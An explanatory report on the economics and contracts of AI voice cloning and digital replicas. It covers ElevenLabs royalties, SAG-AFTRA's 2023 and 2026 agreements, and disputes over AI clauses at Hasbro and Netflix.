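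ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* now lists a price of 8 cents per 1,000 characters for the company's most expressive models, so generating the novel once costs the customer $33.60. If the default rates have not changed, the voice's owner receives between 14 and 38 percent of that and ElevenLabs keeps $21 to $29, from which it also has to pay for computing and model development.

In practice, producers generate many passages more than once. ElevenLabs says independent authors make full-length audiobooks for under $100 in credits, and its $99 monthly plan covers 1,238,000 characters, enough to generate the novel almost three times. A customer who used the whole allowance on one voice would earn its owner $37 at the higher rate. Producers also spend time editing, and Patrick spent 18 hours on a novella that lasts six and a half hours.

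The company puts the cost of conventional production at $3,000 or more, and Patrick put it at $3,000 to $4,000 for one of Abby's books. Only part of this goes to the narrator. ElevenLabs says audiobook narrators earn an average of $250 per recorded hour. At the rate in its price list, about a minute of speech per 1,000 characters, the novel would last seven hours and earn a narrator about $1,750. The owner of a cloned voice would need 139 such novels, at $12.60 each, to earn as much. An author who would otherwise have paid for conventional production saves about $2,900, far more than the voice's owner and ElevenLabs receive together.

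### $22 million among 10,400 creators

Creators had earned $11 million by November 2025 and over $22 million six months later, when more than 10,400 creators were earning money. That is an average of about $2,100 each since the scheme began, and about $175 a month each in the latest half-year. Some joined partway through those six months, so their actual monthly income was somewhat higher.

A few popular voices probably earn much of the money. The top creator earned about $4,000 a month in March 2024, and some voices later earned more than $10,000 a month, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Some AI voice "donors" receive up to USD 10,000 per month*. If 200 voices had each earned $4,000 a month during the latest half-year, they would have taken $4.8 million of the $11 million, leaving the other 10,200 creators an average of about $100 a month.

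ElevenLabs puts the typical income of a non-union voice actor at $40,000 a year. At the latest pace, its payouts total $22 million a year, enough to pay 550 people that income if the other 9,850 received nothing.

The creators whom ElevenLabs features on its website belong to the small group of top earners. Patrick, whose voice customers know as "Christopher", now earns a full-time living from it. In mid-2025 he still had a half-time job at a charity and called the royalties a bonus. Abby earned enough from her voice, "Amelia", to leave her job and write full-time. Jessica Anne Bogart, who has voiced characters in animated series, has earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting.

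*A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes Victoria Lynn Carroll, an actor with ten years of full-time experience who licenses two clones of her voice to AI companies. She spent about a day recording for each clone and now earns over $4,500 a month when people use her voice in AI apps. That is about $54,000 a year, close to the $59,000 that ElevenLabs reports as the income of union voice actors. Carroll says the money has made up for a fall in her ordinary work.

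Royalties from a cloned voice may be less steady than a monthly figure suggests. Average pay per 1,000 characters fell from 2.1–2.6 cents to as little as 0.9 cents in December 2025, according to RoboRhythms' *ElevenLabs voice cloning rewards are shrinking*. On one day, more than 600,000 characters earned $1.75, whereas similar use had once earned about $8. The article is unsigned and doesn't identify the accounts behind its figures, so this is weak evidence of a general fall. A larger share of free users would also lower the average without any change in the rate for paying customers. Still, a creator's earnings can fall while use of their voice grows.

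### The company's revenue and value

Stripe, which handles ElevenLabs' payments, announced that the company had recently passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue (a year's income from subscriptions and contracts at their current level). Payouts of $22 million a year would be about 4 percent of that, much less than the voice's share of the novel. This is partly because enterprise customers provide over half of the company's revenue, and many of them buy telephone agents, which may not use a creator's voice. By November 2026 annual recurring revenue had reached $700 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*.

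Investors valued ElevenLabs at $11 billion in February 2026 and at $22 billion in September. A valuation reflects expected profits far into the future, so creators could not have shared that money this year. The September valuation, however, came from a sale in which employees sold $300 million of their shares to investors, nearly 14 times what all the voice creators together had earned by May. ElevenLabs (2026) announced the sale as a way to let staff share in the value they create.

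The actors Jamie Foxx and Eva Longoria also invested in ElevenLabs, in the round that valued it at $11 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026). By September their stakes had doubled in value on paper. Creators in the Voice Library receive royalties but no shares.

### Famous voices

ElevenLabs runs a separate Iconic Marketplace for celebrities, which it announced in November 2025 with more than 25 voices. Michael Caine was among the first to join, according to ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Adds Well-Known Voices to Its Iconic Marketplace* (2025).

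A company that wants Caine to narrate an advertisement has to submit a request describing the project and its audience, which he or his representatives can refuse. If they approve, the two sides agree a licence, which should specify the uses, countries and period, according to ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*. This can take several weeks. In the Voice Library, by contrast, a creator agrees once to let almost any customer use their voice, at a rate that ElevenLabs sets.

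Caine can get these terms because a customer who wants him has no good substitute, while a publisher looking for a warm British narrator can choose from many. His fame also gives him a stronger legal claim against a soundalike advertisement. ElevenLabs screens ordinary voices for references to celebrities, which makes it harder for a creator to sell an impression of him under his name.

Many of the sellers in the Iconic Marketplace are not performers. Estates or other rights holders decide whether to license the voices of dead performers, including Judy Garland, John Wayne and Laurence Olivier. The toy company Hasbro licenses Optimus Prime, Mr. Potato Head and the suspects from the board game Clue.

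### New customers and lost sessions

The best argument for the marketplace is that many of its customers would never have hired a narrator. Joanna Penn, who hosts The Creative Penn, says most independent authors cannot afford a human narrator, so they can choose only between an AI narrator and no audiobook. Brad Barlow, who runs a small Idaho radio station without production staff, uses the library for nearly all of its commercials and announcements. He also offers 20 voices of his own. Some customers go on to hire the person behind a voice. For example, people who found Bogart's voice in the library have contacted her to book studio sessions.

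This argument depends on how many customers are new. Using the figures for the novel, the voice's owner earns $12.60 in royalties, while a hired narrator would have earned $1,750. Voice workers as a group therefore lose money if more than one in 139 authors who use a cloned voice would otherwise have hired a narrator. Even if every author generated the book three times, the break-even point would be about one in 46. Authors and listeners still benefit from cheaper audiobooks.

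AI is clearly displacing some voice actors, though nobody can attribute all of the lost work to one company. In a 2026 survey by the US National Association of Voice Actors, 21 percent of respondents said they had lost work to AI, up from 14 percent a year earlier, according to 3DM's *AI正在抢走配音演员的饭碗！曝21%从业者已失业* (2026). These actors may not be the ones who collect royalties for cloned voices.

Creators also compete with one another. ElevenLabs advertises more than 17,000 voices for its voice-changing tool, and its similarity search helps customers find voices close to one they like. Barlow uses several voices in rotation at his station. The company also sells its own voices in the library and has offered professional actors an up-front fee to record some of them. A creator who dislikes her rate can leave, but ElevenLabs would lose little.

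Some people have hesitated to join for other reasons. Penn has a clone of her voice that only she can use, and in June 2025 she was still undecided about licensing it. Carroll long feared that she would be training her own replacement, but changed her mind because AI voices were already in use with or without hers, and clients kept sending her videos with one as a temporary voiceover. "That's my 15 cents", she told Royle. In terms of the bargaining formula, she had little to lose by licensing. Every other voice actor can reason the same way, and none can set a minimum price alone, whereas Hollywood's actors have a union that negotiates minimum pay for replicas.

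## Hollywood actors' contracts: digital replicas under a union agreement

SAG-AFTRA is the union of about 160,000 American actors, broadcasters, stunt performers and other entertainment workers. It negotiates minimum pay and conditions for film and television with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. Actors can negotiate for more than the minimum, but producers cannot pay them less. Since 2023 the union has also negotiated minimums for digital replicas, so an actor whom a studio could easily replace no longer has to bargain over her replica entirely alone. Members must work only under union contracts, and SAG-AFTRA applies this rule to any use of their replicas, which keeps members from undercutting one another on non-union productions.

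### The 2023 strike settlement

Actors struck from July to November 2023. Studios have long resisted contract language on technology they do not yet use regularly, which led to a deadlock over AI, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The settlement, in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), regulated replicas without banning them. A studio owns any replica it makes of an actor at work, just as it owns the footage, but it needs the actor's consent for most uses and often has to pay the actor again. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* compares this with the older rules on reusing film clips.

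Some members on the picket lines had called for a complete ban. The union replied that federal labour law limits the subjects it can insist on, and that a ban would not bind companies that have no contract with it.

The union told members that a producer could refuse to hire someone who declined a scan. Producers had already made scans a condition of some jobs, often in the fine print. The settlement requires them to give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at hiring if she is hired later than that, and to get her consent with a signature separate from the rest of her contract. She can therefore decide before she reaches the set, but she may lose the job if she refuses. Unlike a star, an actor with a small part probably can't refuse and still be hired, so the pay rules are likely to help her more than the right to refuse.

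### Replicas made on the job

An *employment-based digital replica* is a digital copy of an actor that a producer makes in connection with her job on a film or show, to portray her in scenes she did not perform. Before using it in that production, the producer must give her a "reasonably specific description" of the use and get her signed consent. The producer needs no consent if the scene stays substantially as performed or scripted, or for routine finishing work such as cosmetic fixes. The rules also don't cover stunts too dangerous for any human or scenes where nobody could recognise her, for example under a mask.

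The time an actor spends being scanned for a digital replica counts as work. According to SAG-AFTRA's member guide *Digital Replicas 101*, an actor scanned on a day with no other paid work normally earns a full day's pay.

When a producer uses a digital replica in the production it was made for, the producer estimates in good faith how many days the actor would have needed to perform those scenes. It pays her for each day at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, and she earns residuals as if she had performed in person. The minimum for an actor hired by the day rose from $1,246 to $1,283 on 1 July 2026, and the weekly minimum is now $4,456, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026).

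Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day at the $1,283 minimum and uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her four more days. It owes her five days' pay, or $6,415, though it could have hired her for the week for $4,456. The replica then makes sense only if it saves something besides her wages, such as time on set. But if the producer estimates that the scenes would have taken two more days instead of four, the studio owes $3,849, less than the weekly rate. The producer makes this estimate, though the contract requires objective criteria for it. The estimate also leaves out idle days between scenes, for which actors who work in person can be entitled to pay.

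Better-paid actors may get nothing extra. A producer owes no additional fee if an actor's salary would have covered the extra days anyway, or if she works under Schedule F, a flat-fee arrangement for higher-paid film actors. It also owes no additional fee for digitally moving an actor from the front seat of a car to the back in a scene she performed.

To use an actor's replica in a different film, the producer has to get new consent and pay at least the day rate, plus any residuals. The producer cannot ask for this consent when first hiring her, except for a set of projects identified at the start, such as a trilogy. In that case, she must also have a job on the later films unless she has died. This rule protects a young actor from signing away her future replicas in a first contract. Her consent continues after her death unless she limited it. If she gave none, the producer has to ask her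 estate, or the union if nobody can find a representative.

### Background actors and outside replicas

Background actors, or extras, earn at least $231 a day. They have the same rights to notice and separate consent, but their pay rule is weaker because the fee for the day of the scan also covers any use of the replica as an extra in the same film. Members pointed out that complicated crowd scenes can take several days. The union answered that a producer cannot use a replica to avoid hiring that person, or to fill the places in a scene that the contract reserves for union extras.

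Both protections have limits. An extra who works one day and then appears as a replica in the crowd of three other scenes gets only her $231, unless she can show that the studio would otherwise have hired her again, which she may have no way of knowing. The contract also reserves a limited number of places for extras, so they run out in a very large crowd. If the producer uses her replica in a speaking or other principal role, however, it has to pay her the actors' minimum of $1,283 for each day she would have worked. If it uses her replica in another film, it has to pay her at least a background actor's daily rate, and again it cannot get her consent in advance.

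An *independently created digital replica* portrays a recognisable actor in a film she was not hired for. She may have made the replica herself and offered it for licence, or the producer may have built it from other material. The 2023 contract required her written consent, except for uses that the US constitution protects as free speech, such as satire and docudrama. It set no minimum price, but the producer had to bargain with her and make pension and health contributions on the agreed amount.

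### Advertising and video games

The union carried its film definitions into a 2024 agreement for network television (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). For advertising, it negotiated a different pay rule without a strike, in a contract with the Joint Policy Committee, the industry's negotiating body (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Under that contract, a performer earns at least 1.5 times the minimum session fee for each commercial in which her replica does what she would have done in person. She also receives the usual fees for the commercial's use, though the producer can count one session fee towards them.

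A performer who works in person at the minimum rate earns one session fee, so using her replica costs the advertiser half a session fee more. The advertiser may still save on travel, crew and studio time, but it cannot use the replica to pay her less unless she earns well above the minimum and her fee already covers the work.

In the contract's own examples, a performer in a yogurt commercial agrees that her replica may float, to represent the lightness of the yogurt. The producer can later show the replica on a magic carpet without asking again, because this still conveys lightness, but needs new consent to show it meditating on a mountain. Her advance consent covers only commercials for the same advertiser and product line that go into production while the producer may still use the original commercial, a period of at most 24 months. After that, the producer has to delete the replica and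 certify the deletion within 90 days, unless she agrees in writing that the producer may keep it.

If a producer first asks for consent to a digital replica on the day of the shoot and the performer refuses, she can lose the job, but the producer still has to pay her for that day.

Video game performers struck for longer, from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. Members ratified the settlement in July 2025. According to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, an employer that uses a performer's vocal replica under the new contract pays her for each line the replica generates, counting about ten words as a line. The employer has to tell her whether the replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will use profanity or racial slurs. When it first hires her, the employer cannot obtain her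 consent for most uses in later games.

Paying by the line resembles the royalties in ElevenLabs' Voice Library, but here the union negotiated the terms. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must also report how it calculated the pay and which characters used a replica. Few performers could otherwise find out how much dialogue in a finished game uses their voice.

### What changed in film and television in 2026

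Talks on the next film and television contract began in February 2026, four months earlier than usual. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director and chief negotiator, told America's Work Force that the early start and the studios' memory of 2023 had made a deal possible. The two sides announced a deal on 2 May, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Many of its AI terms, described in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), close gaps left in 2023.

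The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the actor's "physical participation", but studios can now make a replica from the film's own footage. On a literal reading, such a replica was not employment-based, and it was not independently created either, because the actor was employed on the film. SAG-AFTRA had already told members in *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) that a scan was only one possible way of making an employment-based replica. The 2026 contract confirms this, so replicas made without a scan carry the same rights to consent and pay.

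Another gap let producers, in principle, rewrite a script after the shoot and change the actor's performance to match, because they needed no consent to alter a scene that stayed substantially as scripted. Now a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day she performed the scene.

The new minimum for independently created replicas makes the largest difference to pay. Suppose an actor who isn't famous has a replica of herself, and a producer wants to use it for a scene that would take her one day. Under the old contract, the producer could have paid her $300 with no guaranteed residuals if she agreed, although it would have had to pay her at least $1,246 to play the scene in person. Under the new contract, it must pay her at least $1,283, which is $983 more than in the $300 deal, plus residuals wherever a performance in person would have earned them.

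The minimum appears to be one day's pay for the use of the replica, however many days of work it replaces. If a scene would have taken an actor three days, she might still get only $1,283, whereas an employment-based replica would earn her $3,849. Some actors could also lose deals because of the minimum. Under the bargaining formula, a producer that would pay at most $300 for an actor's replica will not pay $1,283, so she gets nothing. But the producer can no longer use cheap replicas to avoid the day rate, and if it hires another union actor for the scene instead, the members as a group are better off.

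Studios can use a replica to make an actor appear to speak another language, such as Spanish, in her own voice with matching lip movements. The 2023 contract let them do this without her consent. The new contract requires consent, but only for films and shows that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027. The voice actors who would otherwise have recorded the foreign-language version have to rely on their own contracts.

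Replicas also threatened to weaken strikes. In 2024 the union told members that a studio could use a replica during a strike if the actor had agreed to that use beforehand. A studio with enough signed consents could therefore have kept working without its cast. The new contract bars a producer from using a replica during a strike when the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

This rule may be hard to enforce because strikes usually follow the end of a contract. SAG-AFTRA told members in 2023 that, after the 2020 contracts ended, it could not take later disputes under them to arbitration without a separate agreement. If the same happens in 2030, the union may need another way to stop a studio from breaking the rule.

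Producers must restrict access to a replica and make reasonable efforts to keep it secure. A producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for the union's rules, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that company accepts the rules in writing. This reduces the risk that a studio's replicas will end up with a company like Lovo, whose bankruptcy left the actors it had cloned with little prospect of payment. Producers must also have a business reason they can state before they ask for a scan, although they don't have to volunteer it.

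### Synthetic performers

Once replicas cost as much as actors, a studio has more reason to use a synthetic performer, which requires neither pay nor consent. In the earlier example, ten narrators bargaining as a group lost their power when the publisher could make a suitable voice that belonged to none of them. An actors' union faces the same problem, so it has tried to restrict synthetic performers as well as replicas.

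Under the 2023 contract, a producer that used a synthetic performer in place of a union actor had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". Individual actors had a say only if the producer had put their name and a facial feature into the prompt, for example by asking for one actor's eyes and another's mouth, and the result was recognisable.

The 2025 advertising contract went further by prohibiting producers from using synthetic performers "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". A producer that breaks the rule must pay the union's health and pension plans what a human would have earned. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether a producer that complies also owes money. In a law firm's summary, Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues treat the payment as due whenever a producer uses a synthetic performer. If a commercial has no human performers, the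 producer and the union must negotiate the amount.

Observers expected the union to seek something similar in the 2026 film talks. Producers would pay a compensation fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI-generated actress. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not accept it, because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

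The two sides settled on a test instead. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also state that they do not intend to put a Synthetic, the contract's new term for a synthetic performer, in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it adds this value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. A producer must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule, which Crabtree-Ireland expects to take about a month. If the producer breaks these terms, the union can have an outside arbitrator decide the dispute.

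The contract lets the union seek damages greater than the actor's pay, which affects how a studio would weigh the risk of breaking the rule. The minimum pay for a role that would take an actor three days is $3,849. If damages could not exceed that sum, a studio that broke the rule would pay no more than one that hired an actor, and would pay nothing if the union failed to bring a case.

The contract does not define "significant additional value", and critics inside the union have attacked the phrase, according to RedShark News (2026). Crabtree-Ireland says a synthetic might be justified in scenes that would be impossible or too dangerous for a human, or for characters who are themselves artificial. For dangerous scenes, he says, the union would ask why a replica of a member could not do the job. He thinks few synthetics will pass the test because he sees little difference between what they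 and replicas can do. He also argues that a studio cannot know how an arbitrator will rule and that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent".

This argument is plausible for the first few cases, but an arbitrator who accepted a weak justification would show other studios that weak justifications are enough. The phrase also leaves open whether a lower budget counts as value to a film, which the advertising contract expressly rules out as a main reason. An AI-made character with a human actor's voice is, by definition, not a Synthetic. The voice actor gets union pay, but the test doesn't protect the actor who might have played the part on screen.

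Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that bargaining over real projects would let the two sides adapt as the technology develops, and could lead to more concrete rules in the next contract, which is four years away instead of the usual three.

### Training on recorded performances

An AI company that wants to imitate acting in general, rather than a particular actor, needs a large stock of performances, and the studios own a very large one. In 2023 the union obtained only a promise of regular meetings about "appropriate remuneration, if any" for training systems that create synthetic performers. It told members that the courts had not settled whether training requires consent, and that the writers' and directors' unions had not won a ban either. It kept the right to argue that the law already prohibits such training.

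The advertising contract bars producers from using performances made under it to train generative AI, or allowing others to, without the union's consent. SAG-AFTRA (2025) described these as the first restrictions on training with performers' work. A producer can still transfer its rights in a commercial to another company, after which it is no longer responsible for what happens to that commercial.

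The studios conceded much less in 2026. A producer that licenses performances for AI training must notify the union in writing and, if asked, meet to discuss the deal, including any payment to performers. The requirement applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and will use the performances to train a commercial AI system open to the public. A studio that trains a model for its own productions, or licenses its films to a sister company, does not have to give notice under this clause.

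If a studio licenses a thousand films to an AI company for $50 million, it has to tell the union and meet with it, and the union may have to keep the terms confidential. The studio can keep all the money because the contract does not entitle the actors to a share, and the actors cannot withdraw their performances. By contrast, the stock-photo company Shutterstock pays its photographers for training data. If the resulting system helps another company make convincing synthetic performers, the actors' unpaid contribution may have helped create competitors for their work.

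Notice still has some value because the union can learn what the studios charge, which would help it to price training in 2030. It can also publicly criticise a studio that refuses to share the money, provided it does not reveal confidential terms. But the clause does not let the union stop a licence, so its bargaining power over training comes from the threat of future strikes.

### The ratification vote

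Members ratified the contract on 4 June 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)*. Martin Cid Magazine, citing Deadline, reported that 91.42 percent of voters were in favour, on a turnout of 19.25 percent. So about 17.6 percent of eligible members voted for the contract and fewer than 2 percent against. The low turnout makes it hard to tell how the other four-fifths view the AI terms, and those who did vote had to accept or reject the whole package, which included annual raises of 3 percent and a merger of the union's two pension plans.

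Sean Astin, the union's president, told critics of the AI terms that the terms were "in the vanguard" of what any industry wants to achieve. Crabtree-Ireland said the contract would keep synthetics "the exception in our industry instead of the rule". Both claims depend on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value". The minimum payment for replicas needs no interpretation, and an actor who licenses her replica to a studio can already require the producer to pay at least $1,283.

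## Dubbing and children's television: AI clauses in voice actors' contracts

A creator in ElevenLabs' Voice Library agrees only to the sale of a voice clone. Producers of cartoons, games and dubbed series may ask for similar permission in a contract for ordinary voice work, where an actor cannot refuse the AI clause without turning down the job. In 2026 such clauses led to disputes over a British cartoon and Netflix's German dubbing.

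### Child actors on *Peppa Pig*

The American toy company Hasbro owns *Peppa Pig*, a British cartoon for pre-school children. Children voice some of the characters, and new children replace them as they grow up. On 22 June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association, a British group, published an *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026) about a "major studio" with a long-running animated series. The agents wrote that the studio had offered child actors contracts with a clause requiring them to accept the use of AI. They said the clause would let the studio use a child's voice in all the franchise's commercial assets, and that the studio had refused to remove it.

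The agents named neither the studio nor the series, but the trade site Deadline identified the series as *Peppa Pig*, according to The A.V. Club's *Peppa Pig in hot ham water*. Hasbro replied three days after the letter, when more than 900 people had signed it. The company said it could not comment on specific negotiations or contracts and called the protection of child performers "part of our DNA", according to TheWrap's *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*. Walker (2026) noted in *Hasbro Tries To Force Child Actors Into Signing AI Voice Contracts* that Hasbro did not deny the letter was about its show.

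Neither side has published the contract, so it isn't clear how long the permission lasts, whether it covers training or whether the child gets any extra money. The agents' specific allegation concerns commercial use within the franchise. The letter says a parent's approval should never permit a licence to "capture, clone, train, or reuse" a child's voice indefinitely, but the A.V. Club quoted the phrase as if Hasbro were asking for such a licence.

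By early December 2026 the letter had 2,042 signatures, including that of Richard Ridings, who voices Peppa's father. Neither Hasbro nor the agents had announced a change to the clause.

Hasbro has a commercial use for such voices. Three weeks before the letter, it announced a unit called Sixth Wall to license AI versions of its characters to other businesses, starting with 11 of them. Its chief executive suggested using them for store greetings and telephone queues, according to Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026). Axios did not list Peppa among the first characters. Walker thinks Hasbro wants to use the voices in toys and tie-ins without paying the actors to return to the studio.

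A child's voice changes within a few years, so a clone of a seven-year-old's voice will hardly compete with her work as an adult. Under the bargaining formula, she has little future work to protect, which makes her permission cheap. The clone could compete with the next child, though, because a producer with a good clone no longer has to recast the part when the first actor grows up, and the next child has no say in the first child's contract.

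The agents want contracts with children to exclude AI entirely, even if a parent agrees. This would protect the next child too, but it would also stop a family from accepting a fair royalty for a talking toy. A licence that ended at 18 unless the performer renewed it would allow the royalty and still let her decide as an adult. Even with a parent's signature, Hasbro may not be able to enforce the contract. English courts generally enforce a child's contract for work only if the contract as a whole benefits the child, although an otherwise good contract could pass that test despite a bad AI clause.

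### Netflix's clause for German dubbing

Netflix began commissioning a great deal of German dubbing after its attempt to have Germans watch everything in the original language failed badly, according to the voice actor Ranja Bonalana in an interview cited in heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. Its voice actors must sign an Assignment of Rights Agreement with the dubbing studio. Since the beginning of January 2026, some have refused to sign because a new version covers AI. The Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), an association of professional voice actors, supports them and wants consent to AI training to be voluntary, not a condition of employment.

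Much of the disputed wording comes from *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), an agreement between Netflix and the German actors' union, the Bundesverband Schauspiel (BFFS). Netflix needs an actor's separate and express consent to use a digital replica of her voice for a character she was not hired to play, or to use her recordings to make a synthetic voice, one that belongs to no real person, for such a character. The rule on synthetic voices goes beyond the usual rights over a voice, which protect only a recognisable one. Netflix can digitally edit her recordings without her consent as long as the dialogue stays essentially as scripted or recorded.

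Under the most controversial clause, which is more general, the actor gives Netflix any consent it needs to use her recordings to work with "powerful AI systems", optimise them, improve their quality and go on using them "for its purposes". The rights last at least 50 years and bring no additional pay, according to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*. Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* reports that the 2025 agreement left out a payment for AI use because there were no reference points for a fair price.

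Suppose Netflix trains a speech model on recordings by 300 dubbing actors, then uses it to give a minor character a voice that resembles none of them. BFFS's reading is that Netflix would need separate consent from the actors whose work went into the voice, so each of the 300 could refuse. The text supports this, since it expressly leaves the consent rules unaffected by the general clause. But an actor could not recognize herself in such a voice, and the 2025 agreement does not require Netflix to tell her that it used her recordings, whereas the American video game contract requires employers to report which characters used a replica. The separate consent requirement also does not cover training itself. If Netflix used the recordings only to improve software that aligns speech with lip movements, the actor would already have agreed.

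### Two legal opinions

VDS commissioned an opinion from the law firm Spirit Legal, which advised actors not to sign. The firm found that the training clause did not define the type of use clearly, as copyright law requires, and was so broad that it undermined the separate consent for replicas. It also doubted that the consent met European data protection law. Actors could only accept or reject the whole contract, and withdrawing consent would have little effect because current technology cannot completely remove a voice from a trained model. Other terms waived the actors' rights to information and sent disputes to confidential arbitration.

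An actor who signed a contract with an invalid clause would have to challenge the clause at her own expense. No court has yet ruled on AI clauses in dubbing contracts.

BFFS asked the copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke to review the firm's opinion. Wandtke (2026) concluded that the opinion's central findings rested on incorrect legal premises and that the 2025 agreement improved the actors' position, according to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*. VDS members objected that he sits on BFFS's advisory board. BFFS replied that the board takes no part in its decisions and that Wandtke had not been involved in the negotiations. Each organisation paid for an opinion that supports its own position, so neither is a good substitute for a court ruling.

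### Recasting *Lupin*

Netflix called the dispute a misunderstanding of its technical intentions, according to Slator, and warned that if the actors stayed away, it would release titles with only subtitles. It mostly hired other actors instead. In *Stranger Things: Tales From '85*, an animated spin-off, it replaced the German voices of the central characters Hopper and Eleven, and viewers complained under the trailer. Sascha Rotermund and Anne Helm, the German voices of the two leads in *Lupin*, also refused to sign, as did two other actors in the series, according to a second heise online article, *Dispute over AI clause*. By late November Netflix had replaced German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat*, according to *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026).

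On 3 September VDS announced a complaint asking Germany's competition authority to examine whether Netflix is abusing its market position towards dubbing actors (Hesse, 2026, *Netflix unter Druck*). The association is also backing a complaint by several actors to the Berlin data protection authority. Netflix said the complaint "lacked merit" and pointed to its agreements with the union (Crofts, 2026, *Netflix faces German complaints over AI voice training*). In November the dubbing actor Matti Klemm said he planned to sue Netflix (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Synchronsprecher will gegen Netflix wegen Stimme in KI-Training klagen*).

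Later that month Netflix and BFFS agreed on higher pay but left the AI clause in place. From January 2027 the annual pool of extra payments for successful productions will grow from €475,000 to €750,000, and Netflix will cover employers' pension contributions for the dubbing it commissions, according to *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (Schock, 2026). The 15 most successful series share 82.5 percent of the pool, or €618,750. The top series gets about €71,000, which would be €1,775 each if 40 actors split it equally.

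These payments reward popular productions rather than compensate actors for training, so an actor whose recordings trained a model gets nothing from the pool if her series missed the top 15. BFFS has pointed out that an actor who refuses the contract loses both her fee and the chance of a share.

### Françoise Cadol and Lara Croft

Without a clause, an actor may be able to object after a clone of their voice has been used. Françoise Cadol has been the French voice of Lara Croft, the heroine of the *Tomb Raider* video games, since 1996. A 2025 compilation of three older games contained new French lines in an AI clone of her voice. The publisher had neither consulted nor recorded her. It removed the lines after she sent a formal demand that it stop (Mouron, 2026, *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle*).

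She probably succeeded so quickly because the publisher needed only a few lines and removing them cost less than fighting her. Her legal position was strong but not simple. French law gives performers rights in their recorded performances. It also gives people rights over their voices, but Mouron notes that others must be able to connect the voice with the person. French players associate Cadol's voice with a fictional character. Most dubbing actors would have a harder time, because audiences don't connect their voices with a famous character or a name.

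German actors can also object to unauthorised clones of their voices. In August 2025, Manfred Lehmann won a judgment against a YouTuber who had used an AI voice very similar to his, according to CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube*. A broad contract clause is valuable to a producer partly because it provides a defence against such claims.

### Reasons for broad clauses

Producers have practical reasons for wanting wide permission. Months after an actor has left the studio, a line may turn out to be unintelligible, or a distributor may need different dialogue in one country. Wolters Kluwer's *From Hollywood to Germany* points out that AI can also help complete a performance when an actor falls ill, which may avoid recasting the part. A company that expects to sell a series for decades cannot list every later use, and finding hundreds of former actors to ask again may cost more than a small use is worth.

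Most of these needs do not require Netflix's general clause. Under the agreement's editing rules, Netflix can already reduce noise, change pitch, tone and speed, match lip movements and alter dialogue for a particular market without asking. The general clause adds permission to use recordings for AI systems themselves. Netflix could ask for that permission in a separate document with its own payment, so that an actor could decline it and still dub the series. Some would decline, and the others would have a price to compare, which is probably why companies prefer to include the permission in the main contract.

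### California's AB 2602

Some laws regulate how producers word such permissions. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a contract term on digital replicas unenforceable when it meets all of these conditions:

- It lets the other party use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
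- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union whose agreement covers them.

New York has a similar law. In California, a contract need not describe uses that fit its terms and the fundamental character of the original recording, so a producer can still fix a line.

Suppose a Californian actor without a lawyer or a union signs a contract for one cartoon that allows a replica of her voice "for any purpose". If the producer later uses the replica to voice a talking doll instead of hiring her again, she can argue that the term does not bind her. If the contract had specified "dolls and toys based on the character, for five years", the term would probably be enforceable, and she might still have had to accept it to get the job. The law helps her know what she is agreeing to, but it does not set a price for the replica or give her a right to be hired if she refuses.

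AB 2602 also does little about training. The Californian law covers only replicas that are readily identifiable as the performer, so it doesn't cover a model that learns from her recordings without speaking in any real person's voice. If the courts agree with Spirit Legal, the European rules on data protection and standard contract terms would protect the actors in the Netflix dispute better against training.

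### Refusing alone

According to Walker, the actor who voices Mega Man gave up the role in the series' twelfth game after its publisher, Capcom, refused a union contract that barred training AI on actors' voices. One actor's refusal seldom changes an AI clause, because a company that removed it for him would have to expect the same demand from everyone else. Netflix could probably have kept Rotermund by dropping the clause from his contract, but it had to weigh the clause's value across all its German contracts against the value of one familiar voice.

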